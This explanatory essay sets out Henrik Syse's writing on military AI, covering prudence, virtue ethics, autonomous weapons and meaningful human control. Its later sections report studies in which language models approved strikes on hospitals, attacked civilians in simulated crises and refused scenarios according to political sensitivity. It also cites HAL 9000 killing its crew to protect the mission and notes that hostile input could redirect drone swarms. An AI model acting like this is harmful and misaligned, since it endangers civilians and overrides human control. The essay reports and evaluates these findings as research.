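# Henrik Syse on human judgment, prudence and military virtue in war with AI

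## Who Henrik Syse is and what the debate is about

Henrik Syse is a Norwegian philosopher who writes on the ethics of war. He is a research professor at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and a chief editor of the *Journal of Military Ethics*, and he sat on the Norwegian Nobel Committee from 2015 to 2020. Since 2020 he has also worked on artificial intelligence in the armed forces. He examines what commanders may hand over to machines and what happens to soldiers' judgment as software takes over more of the work that used to train it.

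Syse rarely writes about military AI alone, so most of the views on it published under his name are joint views. His usual co-author is Gregory Reichberg, a PRIO colleague who specializes in Thomas Aquinas's thought on war. Syse also wrote one important article with Martin Cook, an emeritus professor at the U.S. Naval War College.

The subject has become much less speculative while Syse has worked on it. In September 2026, Jacobin introduced an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, by saying that AI already kills people, because armed forces increasingly use it to direct weapons with minimal human oversight.

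### Career

Syse took a master's degree at Boston College in 1991 and a doctorate at the University of Oslo in 1997, the year he first came to PRIO. According to PRIO's biography, he has worked there part-time ever since, alongside other jobs. One of these, from 2005 to 2007, was head of corporate governance at Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He also served six years on the Nobel Committee, which awards the Peace Prize, the last four as vice chair.

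His scholarly reputation rests largely on the history of thinking about war. He edited *The Ethics of War* (2006), a reader of classic and contemporary texts, with Reichberg and Endre Begby, and *Religion, War, and Ethics* (2014), a sourcebook of religious traditions, with Reichberg and Nicole Hartwell. He is not a pacifist. He told Bakkevig in *Non-Pacifist Philosophy in Good Faith* that some of his later work can be traced to his six years at a Christian secondary school in Oslo, which he remembers as more pluralistic than many people assumed. According to the University of Oslo, he has also taught at the Norwegian Defence University College.

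Henrik Syse is a research professor at PRIO and professor of peace and conflict studies at Oslo New University College, according to his Ashoka University profile, the most recent account of his posts. In October 2025 the college's page on him still listed him as chief co-editor of the *Journal of Military Ethics*. He shares that job with James L. Cook, a different person from his co-author Martin Cook.

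### The first PRIO project and the texts on military AI

Most of Syse's writing on AI dates from the years of PRIO's *Warring with Machines* project, which ran from January 2020 to December 2023. Reichberg led the project, with funding from the Research Council of Norway, and Syse was one of its members at PRIO. The project aimed to develop moral guidelines for physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning. It focused mainly on the people who serve with AI-enabled machines, at every level of command, and its framework was broadly that of virtue ethics. Partners included the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center and the University of Notre Dame's Technology Ethics Center. Martin Cook was also a member of the project.

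Alongside it, Syse took part in two shorter projects, Algor-ethics in the Emerging Battlespace (2020–2021) and Digital Competence for Defense (2021–2022). The Norwegian Ministry of Defense funded the second, and PRIO says the ministry later held a seminar to discuss a report on the ethics of digital competence in the defence sector.

The earliest of the main texts, Reichberg and Syse's *Applying AI on the Battlefield* (2021), surveys the arguments for and against weapons that choose their own targets. Most of the chapter reports what other people have argued, so not every argument in it can be attributed to Syse. He and Reichberg show their own commitments at the beginning and end. They start from the premise that AI is a tool without agency, so responsibility for any wrong traces back to the humans who propose, design, operate or direct its use. They close with research questions about what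 working with AI does to a soldier's character.

Four items followed in 2023:

- The article with Martin Cook is the fullest statement of what Syse himself thinks. Syse and Cook (2023), in *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers*, go through courage, moderation and prudence, explain what each demands of people who use AI weapons, and propose an added virtue: the ability to tell soldiers and politicians in plain language what a system does.
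- "AI in Cyber Operations" is a chapter on ethical and legal considerations for end-users, which Syse wrote with Reichberg and others.
- "Kan krig være bærekraftig?" ("Can war be sustainable?") is a Norwegian chapter in a volume on sustainability and digitalisation. Syse is its sole author.
- The edited volume contains ten papers and an editorial. Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, put the emphasis on military personnel and on "maintaining clear lines of human responsibility".

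Contributors to that volume do not all agree with Syse or with one another, and his name on the cover does not mean he endorses their arguments. Leonard Kahn looks for an alternative to an outright ban on autonomous weapons, while Richard Dean asks how much weight the public's revulsion at them deserves. Sigurd Hovd, a doctoral researcher on the PRIO project, argues that military institutions are the most likely source of moral de-skilling (the loss of moral judgment through disuse).

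The latest text is a second chapter with Reichberg, *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* (Reichberg and Syse, 2024). The two write much more than before about software that advises human decision-makers, and list the ways its advice can mislead them. They again survey the arguments over autonomous weapons and end with virtue ethics.

As of August 2026, PRIO's bibliography of Henrik Syse's work lists nothing on military AI later than 2024. The 2025 entries are about the ethics of peace negotiations, and the 2026 entry is a chapter on security, freedom and rights, written with Kristoffer Lidén. The newest entries on his PRIO events page, as of March 2026, are two discussions of AI and war from August and October 2023. The August discussion was a panel at Arendalsuka, an annual Norwegian political festival. PRIO advertised it by raising the possibility that machines might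 replace strategic decision-makers as well as foot soldiers. Syse's published position therefore dates from 2021 to 2024, and any claim about how he judges the systems that armies have fielded since then is an inference.

### The current project

Syse still works in the field, however. PRIO's list of his projects includes *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, which began in January 2025 and runs to June 2028. Jovana Davidovic and Reichberg lead it, and the Research Council of Norway again funds it. The project aims to produce risk-assessment tools for defence companies, procurement teams, investors and users, along with guidance for policymakers.

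The earlier project, Warring with Machines, started from the soldier. The new project starts from the whole targeting process and the whole life of an AI tool, from development and testing through purchase to use in the field, and looks for the points where a human check would reduce the risk. The two approaches are compatible, and the new project also studies how humans and machines interact. But extra effort would go to officers' education under the first approach and to testing and procurement under the second. Syse has published nothing so far on how he would divide that effort.

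### Just war and virtue

Most of his vocabulary comes from two older bodies of thought. One is the just war tradition, which has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns when a state may go to war, which depends on whether the cause is just, whether a legitimate authority has made the decision, and whether the intention is right. *Jus in bello* concerns the limits on how those who fight may act once the war has begun. Kahn, in his paper for Lucas and colleagues, uses four requirements that cover most of *jus in bello*. An action must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from non-combatants, not target non-combatants, and keep incidental harm to them as low as possible. These rules bind soldiers on both sides alike, whichever side has the just cause, according to the view that the political theorist Michael Walzer called the moral equality of combatants.

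Arguments about AI weapons mostly concern *jus in bello*, such as whether a machine can tell fighters from civilians. But at least one common worry concerns *jus ad bellum*. Political leaders may start wars more readily if they expect to lose robots instead of soldiers.

Virtue ethics starts from the character traits a person needs to act well, rather than from rules or outcomes. It goes back mainly to Aristotle, who held that a virtue lies between two opposite failings, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Syse and Cook keep the traditional distinction, in which people gain intellectual virtues mainly by learning, and moral virtues such as courage by training and habit.

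Armies have adopted this approach because rules of engagement cannot cover every situation, and a soldier who has learned only to follow rules may carry out a criminal order without noticing that it is criminal. Many armed forces therefore treat character as a necessary counterpart to rules and try to form it in training. According to Reichberg and Syse, the virtues serve in this training to build a soldier's identity, discipline and conscience, as well as the cohesion of the unit. Remote warfare has not clearly made this approach obsolete. *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025), a paper in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, cites the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that martial virtues still guide decisions when the fighter is far from the target.

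For Syse, the most important virtue in this debate is prudence (Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom), the trained ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. Prudence combines understanding with a will to do good, and one of the main arguments against autonomous weapons is that a machine has no such will.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a human, who decides. A program that marks a shape in a drone image as a tank and proposes a strike is decision support. If it also launches the missile, it is part of an autonomous weapon.

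The philosophers Reichberg and Syse treat autonomy as a matter of degree, using a scale from the defence analyst Paul Scharre. At the bottom are automatic devices, such as an improvised bomb, which react when something crosses a threshold. Automated weapons, such as a precision-guided munition, follow more complex rules. An autonomous system receives a goal and selects the means itself. On this definition, complexity alone does not make a weapon autonomous. A cruise missile may run a very intricate program, but someone else has fixed in advance how it reaches its target. Reichberg and Syse also warn that people tend to call a machine autonomous when they cannot follow its workings, and to downgrade it to "automated" once they can.

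The usual shorthand for the human's part is the loop, meaning the cycle that runs from observing a target to attacking it.

| The human is | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must approve each attack | Software identifies an enemy artillery piece, and an operator decides whether to fire |
| On the loop | Supervises and can veto | The Aegis naval combat system in autonomous mode engages incoming missiles while the crew watches |
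| Out of the loop | Only activates the weapon | The Israeli-made Harpy searches an area and destroys radar installations that nobody picked out beforehand |

These are modes of operation, and a single machine may be capable of all three. A navy can buy Aegis for supervised use and switch it to a more autonomous mode during a battle. A rule about which machines are permitted would therefore settle less than it seems to, and much depends on the person who chooses the mode.

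The table also makes decision support look safer than it may be. A human who approves each strike counts as being in the loop, whether they think for twenty minutes or two seconds. Reichberg and Syse discuss several ways such approval can go wrong, including information overload, automation complacency and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against other evidence or one's own judgment. An officer who approves everything on the screen still has the right to decide but is no longer using it. This is why there are calls for "meaningful" human control, which is real and not merely formal, though exactly what it requires is disputed.

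### Syse's position

Syse and his co-authors hold that AI is a tool and that machines will most likely never possess virtues in any real sense. They conclude that the people who develop, command and operate these machines need those virtues all the more. Syse does not reject military AI. He and Cook accept even the autonomous mode of a system like Aegis when missiles arrive too fast for humans to react, provided that the commander knows how the system works, can monitor it and can explain its use afterwards. He and Reichberg disagree with writers who suggest that automation makes rules more important to armies and character less so. They argue that it makes the question of virtue more pressing, because the soldier's own role and competence are under strain.

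Others disagree with him, or would put the weight elsewhere, on three questions:

1. May armies delegate lethal decisions to machines? The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots, which feel neither fear nor rage, could keep to the laws of war better than soldiers do.
2. What makes human control real? Syse looks first to the character and training of the people involved, while others look to the design of the weapon or to the institution around the soldier.
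3. Who answers for the wrongs that such weapons cause, and is a ban the right response? Some philosophers fear cases in which no human can fairly take the blame, and groups such as Human Rights Watch want a ban on autonomous weapons.

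## Can a machine have the judgment that killing in war requires?

Ronald Arkin's case for letting machines decide starts from how badly soldiers often behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he expects robots to act better in battle than people do, though not perfectly, and he thinks human conduct sets a low standard. In a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10 percent of soldiers and Marines in Iraq admitted mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly destroying property. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even trained ones, to obey the laws of war amid its horrors.

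A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. It feels neither fear nor anger. It can carry better sensors than a soldier and combine reports from more sources. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes. Arkin also hopes that robots would escape "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency probably contributed to the USS Vincennes crew's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. None of these advantages requires a machine with a mind of its own, and Arkin does not mean free will when he refers to autonomy.

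The philosopher Bradley Strawser starts from a simpler premise, that a commander who sends someone to do something worthwhile should not expose that person to lethal risk that does nothing to achieve the aim. He reaches a stronger conclusion, that the commander has a duty to use an uncrewed aircraft if it can do the job as well as a crewed one. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of moving fighters away from their enemies for protection. The argument fits remotely piloted drones best, because a human still makes the decision. It supports autonomous weapons only if the machine judges targets at least as well as the pilot would, so in that case it depends on Arkin's argument.

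Arkin's evidence shows that soldiers fall short of the law, but not that a robot would come closer to it. He himself lists the unsolved problems, including how to put the laws of war into a form a machine can reason with and how to tell combatants from non-combatants. Some of the killing he describes would also continue if robots replaced soldiers. The reasons he gives for why people kill civilians include strategic usefulness and the wish to remove future fighters. Commanders can make killing for either reason a policy, and an obedient robot would carry it out more dependably than a conscript with doubts.

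### The argument from prudence

In their 2021 chapter Reichberg and Syse set out a reply that goes back to Aristotle. Its target is the idea, associated with Socrates, that virtue is a kind of knowledge, so that anyone who knew enough would act well. They see the attempt to program ethics into machines as the latest version of that idea. The argument has five steps:

1. Battle is full of contingency. Weapons fail, buildings may or may not be standing, and the opponents are people who choose freely how to react.
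2. No reasoning done beforehand, however sophisticated, can therefore settle what a soldier ought to do here and now.
3. A will set on the good makes up for the missing knowledge. The intellect supplies a general truth, such as that one must never intentionally harm non-combatants. The will, which wants particular things ("I do not want to harm this person"), directs attention to what matters morally in the scene and helps decide what comes first.
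4. A machine can imitate human cognition, but it has no will.
5. A machine therefore cannot have prudence, and so it cannot be a trustworthy substitute for human combatants.

Thomas Aquinas held that war calls for its own form of this virtue, *prudentia militaris*, or military prudence. In the *Summa Theologiae* he grants that soldiering is partly an art, with rules for using weapons and horses properly, but he treats directing a war towards the common good as a matter of prudence, chiefly the commander's. One could therefore say that a machine has the art of soldiering but lacks prudence. But if prudence belongs mainly to the commander, a prudent commander might use machines that lack it, as commanders have always used artillery. To make their argument, Reichberg and Syse therefore have to assume that the individual decision to kill calls for prudence too.

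An example they borrow from the ethicist Patrick Lin and colleagues suggests why it might. A surgeon holding a knife bends over a wounded fighter. Nearby stands a robot that obeys Isaac Asimov's First Law of robotics, which forbids it to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The robot detects a person, a blade and a body on the ground. If the person is about to stab the fighter, the law requires the robot to step in. If the person is operating, stepping in may kill the patient. Waiting isn't safe either, because the law also forbids harmful inaction. Adding rules does not help much. "Protect the wounded" and "never attack medical staff" would lead to opposite actions, and the robot cannot choose between them until it has worked out whether the person is attacking or operating. A soldier would notice the medical bag, the bandages and the comrades standing by without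 alarm.

This is the frame problem, the difficulty of recognising which features of a situation are relevant, so that the right rule is applied. Reichberg and Syse use the example of the surgeon when discussing how to program ethics, before they turn to prudence, and it supports only part of their later argument. It shows that rules are useless until something recognises the situation, but it doesn't settle whether only a being with a will can recognise a surgeon.

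### Emotion, dignity and shared risk

The chapter contains three more objections of principle, and Reichberg and Syse do not support them all equally. They state the conclusion about prudence in their own voice, without replying to it. Oddly, their abstract names the other three objections but not prudence. Prudence is also central for Syse and Cook, so it is reasonable to attribute the argument to Syse as well as to Reichberg.

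The objection from emotion reverses Arkin's main point. Emotions can distort judgment, but they can also correct it, as when a soldier feels mercy and refuses a wrongful order. If hackers reprogrammed a robot to commit atrocities, it would have no emotions that could make it refuse. Reichberg and Syse attribute this view to opponents of autonomous weapons, citing Johnson and Axinn among others, and do not rebut it. Syse seems sympathetic to it. In the later article, he and Cook consider how fear helps people understand what is at stake.

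Reichberg and Syse are more critical of the argument from dignity. Johnson and Axinn compare an armed robot to a high-tech mousetrap and hold that a human being should not die in one. Their argument rests on Thomas Nagel's idea that soldiers respect each other even in killing, because each targets the other as a person who is doing the same. Reichberg and Syse reply that this describes chivalry better than modern war. Bombing from high altitude and roadside bombs are just as impersonal, and few people want to ban them for that reason. They also object that Johnson and Axinn allow automatic weapons to guard a zone with clear advance warning, since anyone who enters may be presumed hostile. A combatant who walks onto a battlefield has been warned too, so the exception could cover most of the cases the rule is meant to forbid. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, likewise finds the case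 that these weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, though still strong enough to support the prohibition campaigners want.

According to the objection from shared risk, soldiers may kill one another only because each side endangers the other. On this view, an army that sends robots against people runs no such risk and so loses its right to kill. Arkin answers that robots will one day fight only robots. Reichberg and Syse doubt this, because the side that lost its robots would probably fight on with people. They take two other replies more seriously. Some philosophers hold that soldiers with a just cause may fight without facing any risk, and James Cook warns against romanticising danger when technology can protect one's own troops. Reichberg and Syse do not choose between these positions.

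### Does a machine without prudence act worse?

Even if no machine will ever have prudence, a machine would not necessarily treat civilians worse than soldiers do. Kahn, writing for Lucas and colleagues, proposes that an autonomous weapon shows basic respect for human dignity if it acts as a responsible combatant would, whatever goes on inside it. Kahn leaves open whether any weapon can meet this standard. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) ask instead whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, and they conclude that some killer robots will pass that test.

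Step 3 of the argument from prudence is open to this kind of reply because the will's role in that step is to make up for knowledge that nobody can have. If something else filled that role equally well, the lack of a will would no longer matter to the people in the line of fire.

Syse could answer in two ways. He could say that killing is wrong unless the killer acts for the right reasons, even when the outcome is identical. That answer comes close to the argument from dignity, which he and Reichberg have weakened. Or he could base his answer on the word "trustworthy". A machine's test record covers situations like those in the tests, whereas a soldier's decency gives some reason to expect decent conduct in a situation that nobody foresaw. Reichberg and Syse describe a Soviet colonel whose computer reported an American missile attack with its highest level of confidence. He suspected a fault,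 paused and called the operators on the ground, who had detected nothing. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a missile. The colonel doubted the report, whereas people aboard the Vincennes saw what they expected to see.

This second answer is better, but it makes the argument depend partly on a prediction about performance, which requires a fair comparison. Reichberg and Syse compare the machine with a prudent soldier, while Arkin compares it with the soldiers an army actually has. In the survey that Arkin uses, 28 percent of soldiers and 31 percent of Marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite ethics training. Prudence has to be developed, and many nineteen-year-old soldiers have not yet developed it. However, a flaw in a targeting program is present in every copy, whereas one soldier's bad judgment is confined to that soldier.

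### What machines can do now

Several of the chapter's objections do not depend on the will. Reichberg and Syse list these separately as pragmatic objections, such as hacking, unpredictable software and the difficulty of reading context. For example, they wrote that people are good at telling whether others are acting from anger or fear, which matters when fighters wear no uniform, and that machines at the time largely could not do this.

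Both halves of that claim now look doubtful. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a standard test of naming the emotion shown in a photograph of a person's eyes. The model got 90 percent right, against an average of 71 percent for more than 17,000 people. People also do not always read emotions well. In *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, a study of faces on video, ten psychology students chose among five categories. They recognised fear 19 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent, and a computer classifier did better.

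Machines find it harder to read emotion from moving bodies than from still images of eyes. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026) tested three of Google's Gemini models on short clips. People recognised 77 percent of the negative emotions in body movement, while the models recognised between 51 and 59 percent and often mistook fear for shame. In *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell from about 72 percent on posed photographs to below 30 percent on more natural video. The systems in these studies are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, so the figures are a minimum for what those models can do. But even a system that recognised fear perfectly could not use it to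 identify combatants, since civilians under attack are afraid too.

The ability to read context matters more because, according to step 3, it comes from the will. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this ability almost directly in *Discerning What Matters*. On twelve ethical cases from earlier research, none of six language models did worse than lay people on any of five measures. The researchers then wrote new cases that mixed the morally relevant details in with irrelevant ones. On these, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant details.

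Newer models look better on a different task. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write marking schemes for moral dilemmas and compared these with schemes by professional philosophers. Three leading models covered between 84 and 89 percent of the philosophers' points. But Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for a laptop, covered 81 percent, which is a reason to question what the task measures. *WARBENCH*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested the same small model and eight others on decisions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Llama 3.2 3B complied with the law of war only 31 percent of the time. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals with no sign that they had taken the hospitals' protected status into account. A model can apparently list moral considerations when asked for a list but miss them when asked for a plan of attack,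 which fits Aristotle's view that prudence requires more than knowing general principles.

The best model in that test, Claude Opus 4.6, complied 92 percent of the time. When models broke the law, it was mainly because they had not recognised that a legal constraint applied, which is the surgeon problem again. Their tactical decisions were also worse in cities and against insurgents than in open country and wars between states. Li and colleagues did not test soldiers on the scenarios, so the 92 percent figure neither confirms nor refutes Arkin's comparison. The gap between large and small models matters in practice because one military reason for autonomy is that a weapon may lose its communications link and must then rely on whatever software fits on board.

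Arkin's picture of the machine is also out of date. He imagined a program that follows rules and is immune to human failings. Language models learn from human writing, and they can go wrong without feeling anything. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models. All three attacked some civilian targets, and on average they accepted more harm to civilians in the late turns than in the early ones, an increase that rage can't explain. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent.

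The objection from emotion also needs revision, since some machines now refuse orders. The three commercial models in Li and colleagues' test declined between 8 and 18 percent of the scenarios. All three refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was comparable. These refusals seem to depend on how politically sensitive the subject is, whereas a soldier who balks at shooting prisoners is responding to the prisoners. Whoever retrains the model can also remove its refusals.

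The argument from prudence is therefore strongest where a scene is hard to interpret, as in a crowded city or an insurgency. It is weak when a ship's defences fire at incoming missiles, because almost nothing there needs interpreting. That fits Syse and Cook's acceptance of Aegis in its autonomous mode.

It is also an argument against replacing soldiers, and some defenders of military AI say the debate should not be about replacement. Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force intelligence officer, asks instead how human and machine judgment can complement each other. The Swedish Defence University's *Open seminar* (2026) paired him with the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who studies how military AI affects moral responsibility. Some evidence supports Dear. When Akben and colleagues pooled the votes of people and GPT-4o on the eye photographs, mixed groups did better than groups of only people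 or only GPT-4o. But the people and GPT-4o had answered independently, whereas an officer at a targeting screen usually sees the machine's answer first.

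## What makes human control real: the character and training of soldiers

"Meaningful human control" seems to require at least that a person has enough time, information and understanding to make their own decision, and the power to enforce it. Beyond that, people can mean quite different things by the phrase.

Jovana Davidovic, a senior researcher at PRIO, thinks this vagueness makes the phrase a poor basis for policy. According to PRIO (2025), she argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that most proposals for managing the risks of AI in war call for meaningful human control or "appropriate human judgment" without specifying why humans should be involved, what kind of involvement is needed, or exactly what the policy governs. Once a policy specifies these, designers and armies can work out where to place a human, what that person needs to know, and who should supervise the process. Davidovic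 had already written about the purpose of control in a paper for Lucas and colleagues.

What human control requires depends on its purpose. A human who is there to catch the machine's mistakes needs evidence from another source, and a second computer might do the job better. If the human is there to answer for the strike, they need authority and a record of what they knew. An officer clicking through a queue of targets could be answerable for every one of them without catching any mistakes. If the purpose is for a person to weigh the death of another person, the human would still be necessary however accurate the machine became.

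### Control of the mind as well as the weapon

Readers have to infer Syse's standard for meaningful human control. The phrase does not appear in the body of his 2021 chapter with Reichberg or in his 2023 Norwegian chapter. It appears once in his article with Martin Cook, in a remark that writers on military AI often call the loss of such control the foremost challenge. Syse and Cook take this loss to mean that there is less room for moral judgment, but they do not say how to tell when control is meaningful.

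In his Norwegian chapter, published by the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences (NTVA), Syse turns to Augustine, the late Roman theologian often named as a founder of the just war tradition. Augustine held that the greatest evil in war is probably the brutality, love of destruction and *libido dominandi* (lust to dominate others) that arise in people's hearts, rather than the killing and destruction themselves. Syse concludes that the ethics of war is largely about controlling the most destructive forces in the human mind and in political society, as well as controlling weapons. He therefore puts military discipline and *dannelse* (the formation of a person's character) alongside strict rules on types of weapon.

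His example is the Second World War, in which the side that defended the rule of law ended up firebombing civilians and dropping atomic bombs. Humans were in the loop throughout, and the bombs largely worked as intended. The people using them lacked restraint, and a rule requiring human approval of each attack would not have given it to them.

Syse describes two further ways of losing control once AI is part of the weapon. People may give a system wide powers without knowing what it will do with them. He illustrates this with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills the crew because it calculates that they endanger the mission. An enemy may also feed the system hostile input. A virus could redirect a swarm of drones or make them collide, and spread to other swarms before anyone noticed. Syse suspects that people greatly underestimate this vulnerability, which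 grows with every new dependence on advanced software.

Good character is a limited defence here, because even a decent, well-trained operator cannot sense a virus in a swarm. Character matters earlier, when a commander decides whether to rely on the swarm at all, and after that much depends on engineers.

### Virtue or rules?

In 2016 the political theorist Marcus Schulzke argued that uncrewed weapons should make armies rely more on rules and less on virtue. According to Reichberg and Syse's 2021 summary, his reason was that machines cannot have virtues but can follow programmed rules. Reichberg and Syse reject his conclusion and say that virtue is more pressing in the face of AI.

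Andrew Rebera and Nathan Wood give a fuller and rather different account of Schulzke in *Virtues and Rules in War*. In their reconstruction, the rules are for people, and how many rules someone can follow depends on the situation. A soldier under fire has no time to interpret complicated rules, so training in virtue serves better. A drone pilot far from the front can rest and delay a decision without getting hurt, so armies can ask the pilot to follow more rules, and more demanding ones. Rules also make conduct more uniform, which helps planning, and make it easier for superiors to check what someone did.

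This version, in which the human matters but rules are the better guide, is harder for Syse to answer. Rebera and Wood reply that a rule is easy to apply mainly when the right action is obvious anyway. In a hard case, someone has to interpret the rule, and that takes practical wisdom. They add that a soldier should suspect a rule that gives a clear answer where a person of good character would hesitate. Their reply is less convincing on oversight, since an investigator can compare a strike with a written rule more easily than with what a merciful person would have done.

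Rebera and Wood agree with Syse only in part. They argue that practical wisdom, the ability to recognise and weigh what matters morally, is not unique to virtue ethics. David Fisher, who judges actions by their consequences, also wants soldiers trained in it. Armies may therefore need to train judgment, as Syse says, even if virtue ethics is not the best theory of what soldiers ought to do. Syse could answer that prudence in his sense includes a will set on the good as well as skill in weighing. But an instructor might design much the same course on either view.

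Reichberg and Syse did not claim in 2021 to have worked all this out. They ended their chapter with four questions for research:

1. Which human qualities must go on guiding decisions in war, and how can armies use AI without weakening them?
2. Does the Stoic ideal of calm, which many soldiers admire, undervalue emotions such as fear, doubt and remorse, and how will AI change the way people understand and develop them?
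3. The Socratic tradition treats dialogue as necessary for virtue. Is a machine that can use language a real and trustworthy partner in such a dialogue?
4. Which virtues matter most for people who fight alongside AI, and does working with it change those virtues?

The question about dialogue has become much more practical since then, because language models can now discuss a plan of attack fluently. These include small models of the kind that often approved strikes on hospitals in Li and colleagues' test, so fluency is poor evidence that a model is trustworthy.

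### What Syse and Cook ask of commanders

The article with Cook comes closest to saying which virtues matter. In Plato's dialogue *Laches*, the general Nicias defines courage as knowing what one ought to fear. Applying this to AI weapons, Syse and Cook want users to work through worst-case scenarios, define points of no return and always have access to someone who can explain the machine. Moderation, which they take from Plato's *Charmides*, is self-knowledge. Commanders should know the limits of the machine and of their own understanding of it. Syse and Cook see a particular danger in feeling almost all-powerful while sitting somewhere safe.

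Prudence in this setting is largely the ability to judge how much risk and uncertainty a system brings. Several commanders of ships equipped with Aegis said in interviews that they were very reluctant to switch it to autonomous mode and would consider it only in the most contested environments. Their reluctance shows that they took the uncertainty seriously, though not that they judged it correctly.

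Syse and Cook's main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet colonel who doubted his computer's missile warning in 1983. Procedure required him to pass the alerts to his superiors. He reasoned, among other things, that a real attack would have involved more missiles. Syse and Cook see this as prudence because he combined general knowledge of how such attacks work with the moral courage to act on it. The case also counts against relying on rules alone. But Petrov is famous because he was right, and an officer who dismissed a real warning might have reasoned just as he did. Syse and Cook admit that a wrong hunch would have meant utter disaster for the Soviet Union.

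Syse and Cook think prudence is needed beyond the people who operate the machines, because detailed knowledge of AI will be concentrated among specialists while politicians and senior officers decide what to build and use. They therefore propose an added virtue, which they call storytelling, of explaining a system in plain language. The explanation should also cover where the technology may lead and what the alternatives are. They begin from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who imagined people still using the words of science after losing the knowledge that gave them meaning. Officers might likewise keep talking about "proportionality" when nobody in the room understood what the system was doing.

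Their everyday example is a restaurant that one of them half remembered. His daughter told him to check Google, which had recorded his visit almost exactly a year before. He had once ticked a box that let the company use his location, but had learned very little from the legal text about what agreeing would mean in practice or what his alternatives were.

For Syse and Cook, a good storyteller avoids both impenetrable technical language and fantasy, whether optimistic or frightening. They suggest that perhaps every maker of high-technology weapons should have to employ a chief storytelling officer. But this officer would work for the company selling the weapon and could tell a clear but false story, so somebody independent would need to check it against test results.

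The proposal has to fit with their modest view of explainable AI, the ideal that people should be able to understand, predict and retrace what a system does. They consider the strict version unrealistic, since most people cannot explain every part of their car or computer either. They also say that full explainability to the user should not constrain the development of AI. They require predictable behaviour instead. Rigorous testing should show that given inputs lead to reliable outputs, even if the algorithm remains a black box to most users, and commanders should keep monitoring the outputs in case it fails. The storyteller would then explain what the system does and where it goes wrong, without explaining every calculation. This approach relies heavily on testing, which is difficult because an enemy has every reason to produce inputs that no test included.

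Syse and Cook return to fear at the end of the article, this time as a motive for states. They describe an arms race in which some participants may care little about common ethical limits. They hope that a shared, rational fear of the technology could help rivals agree on restraint, as they think it did with nuclear disarmament. That also depends on storytelling, because exaggerated fear or fear of the wrong thing would be a poor basis for agreement.

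### How a human in the loop loses control

Syse and Cook expect human judgment to work fairly well when software nominates targets. A program may identify a tank, an artillery piece or a command post, and since this is not always extremely urgent, human targeteers can "presumably" examine the nomination and agree or disagree. But they may have hundreds of nominations to get through, and no evidence except what the program shows them, which could make it hard to examine each one properly.

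In their 2024 chapter, Reichberg and Syse name five things that can go wrong with machine recommendations. Two of them, overfitting and classification, begin in the data. Overfitting, in its usual sense, happens when a program learns accidental features of its training examples. If enemy trucks always stood beside tents in the training pictures, the program may have learned to look for tents. Classification is a problem because the program must sort what it detects into categories that somebody chose in advance. A farmer carrying a rifle may fit none of them well, but the program will still label him.

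The other three (information overload, automation bias and complacency) concern the person reading the screen. Complacency sets in when a system has worked well for so long that its user stops checking. Better software does not simply remove this danger, because an operator who sees one error in ten thousand recommendations gets almost none of the regular practice at spotting errors that one error in ten would give.

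These failures can occur together. Suppose the label "truck" is wrong, forty more nominations are waiting, and the last five hundred were correct. The officer can still veto the strike and may have excellent character. How often trained officers would approve such a strike is an empirical question that no account of virtue can settle. A good experiment would mix wrong recommendations with right ones and compare officers who see the machine's answer with officers who judge the images unaided. Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure, because a good machine raises it even when the officers have stopped thinking.

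Syse and Cook propose training people to know when to trust a system and when to override it. Soldiers already learn to recognise a gun that is about to misfire or a compass that gives faulty readings. Not everyone needs the same depth of training, and Syse and Cook do not expect every user to understand the technology fully. Lower ranks should learn to operate the system and recognise when trusting it is dangerous. The training should not make people too cautious, because hesitation can be lethal when time is short.

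Navigators can doubt a compass because they can check it against landmarks or other instruments. Petrov, too, could call the operators of ground radar. Even a well-trained officer has no such check if the program that nominated the target also provides the only view of it. Real control in that case depends on designers who provide a second source of information and commanders who allow time to use it.

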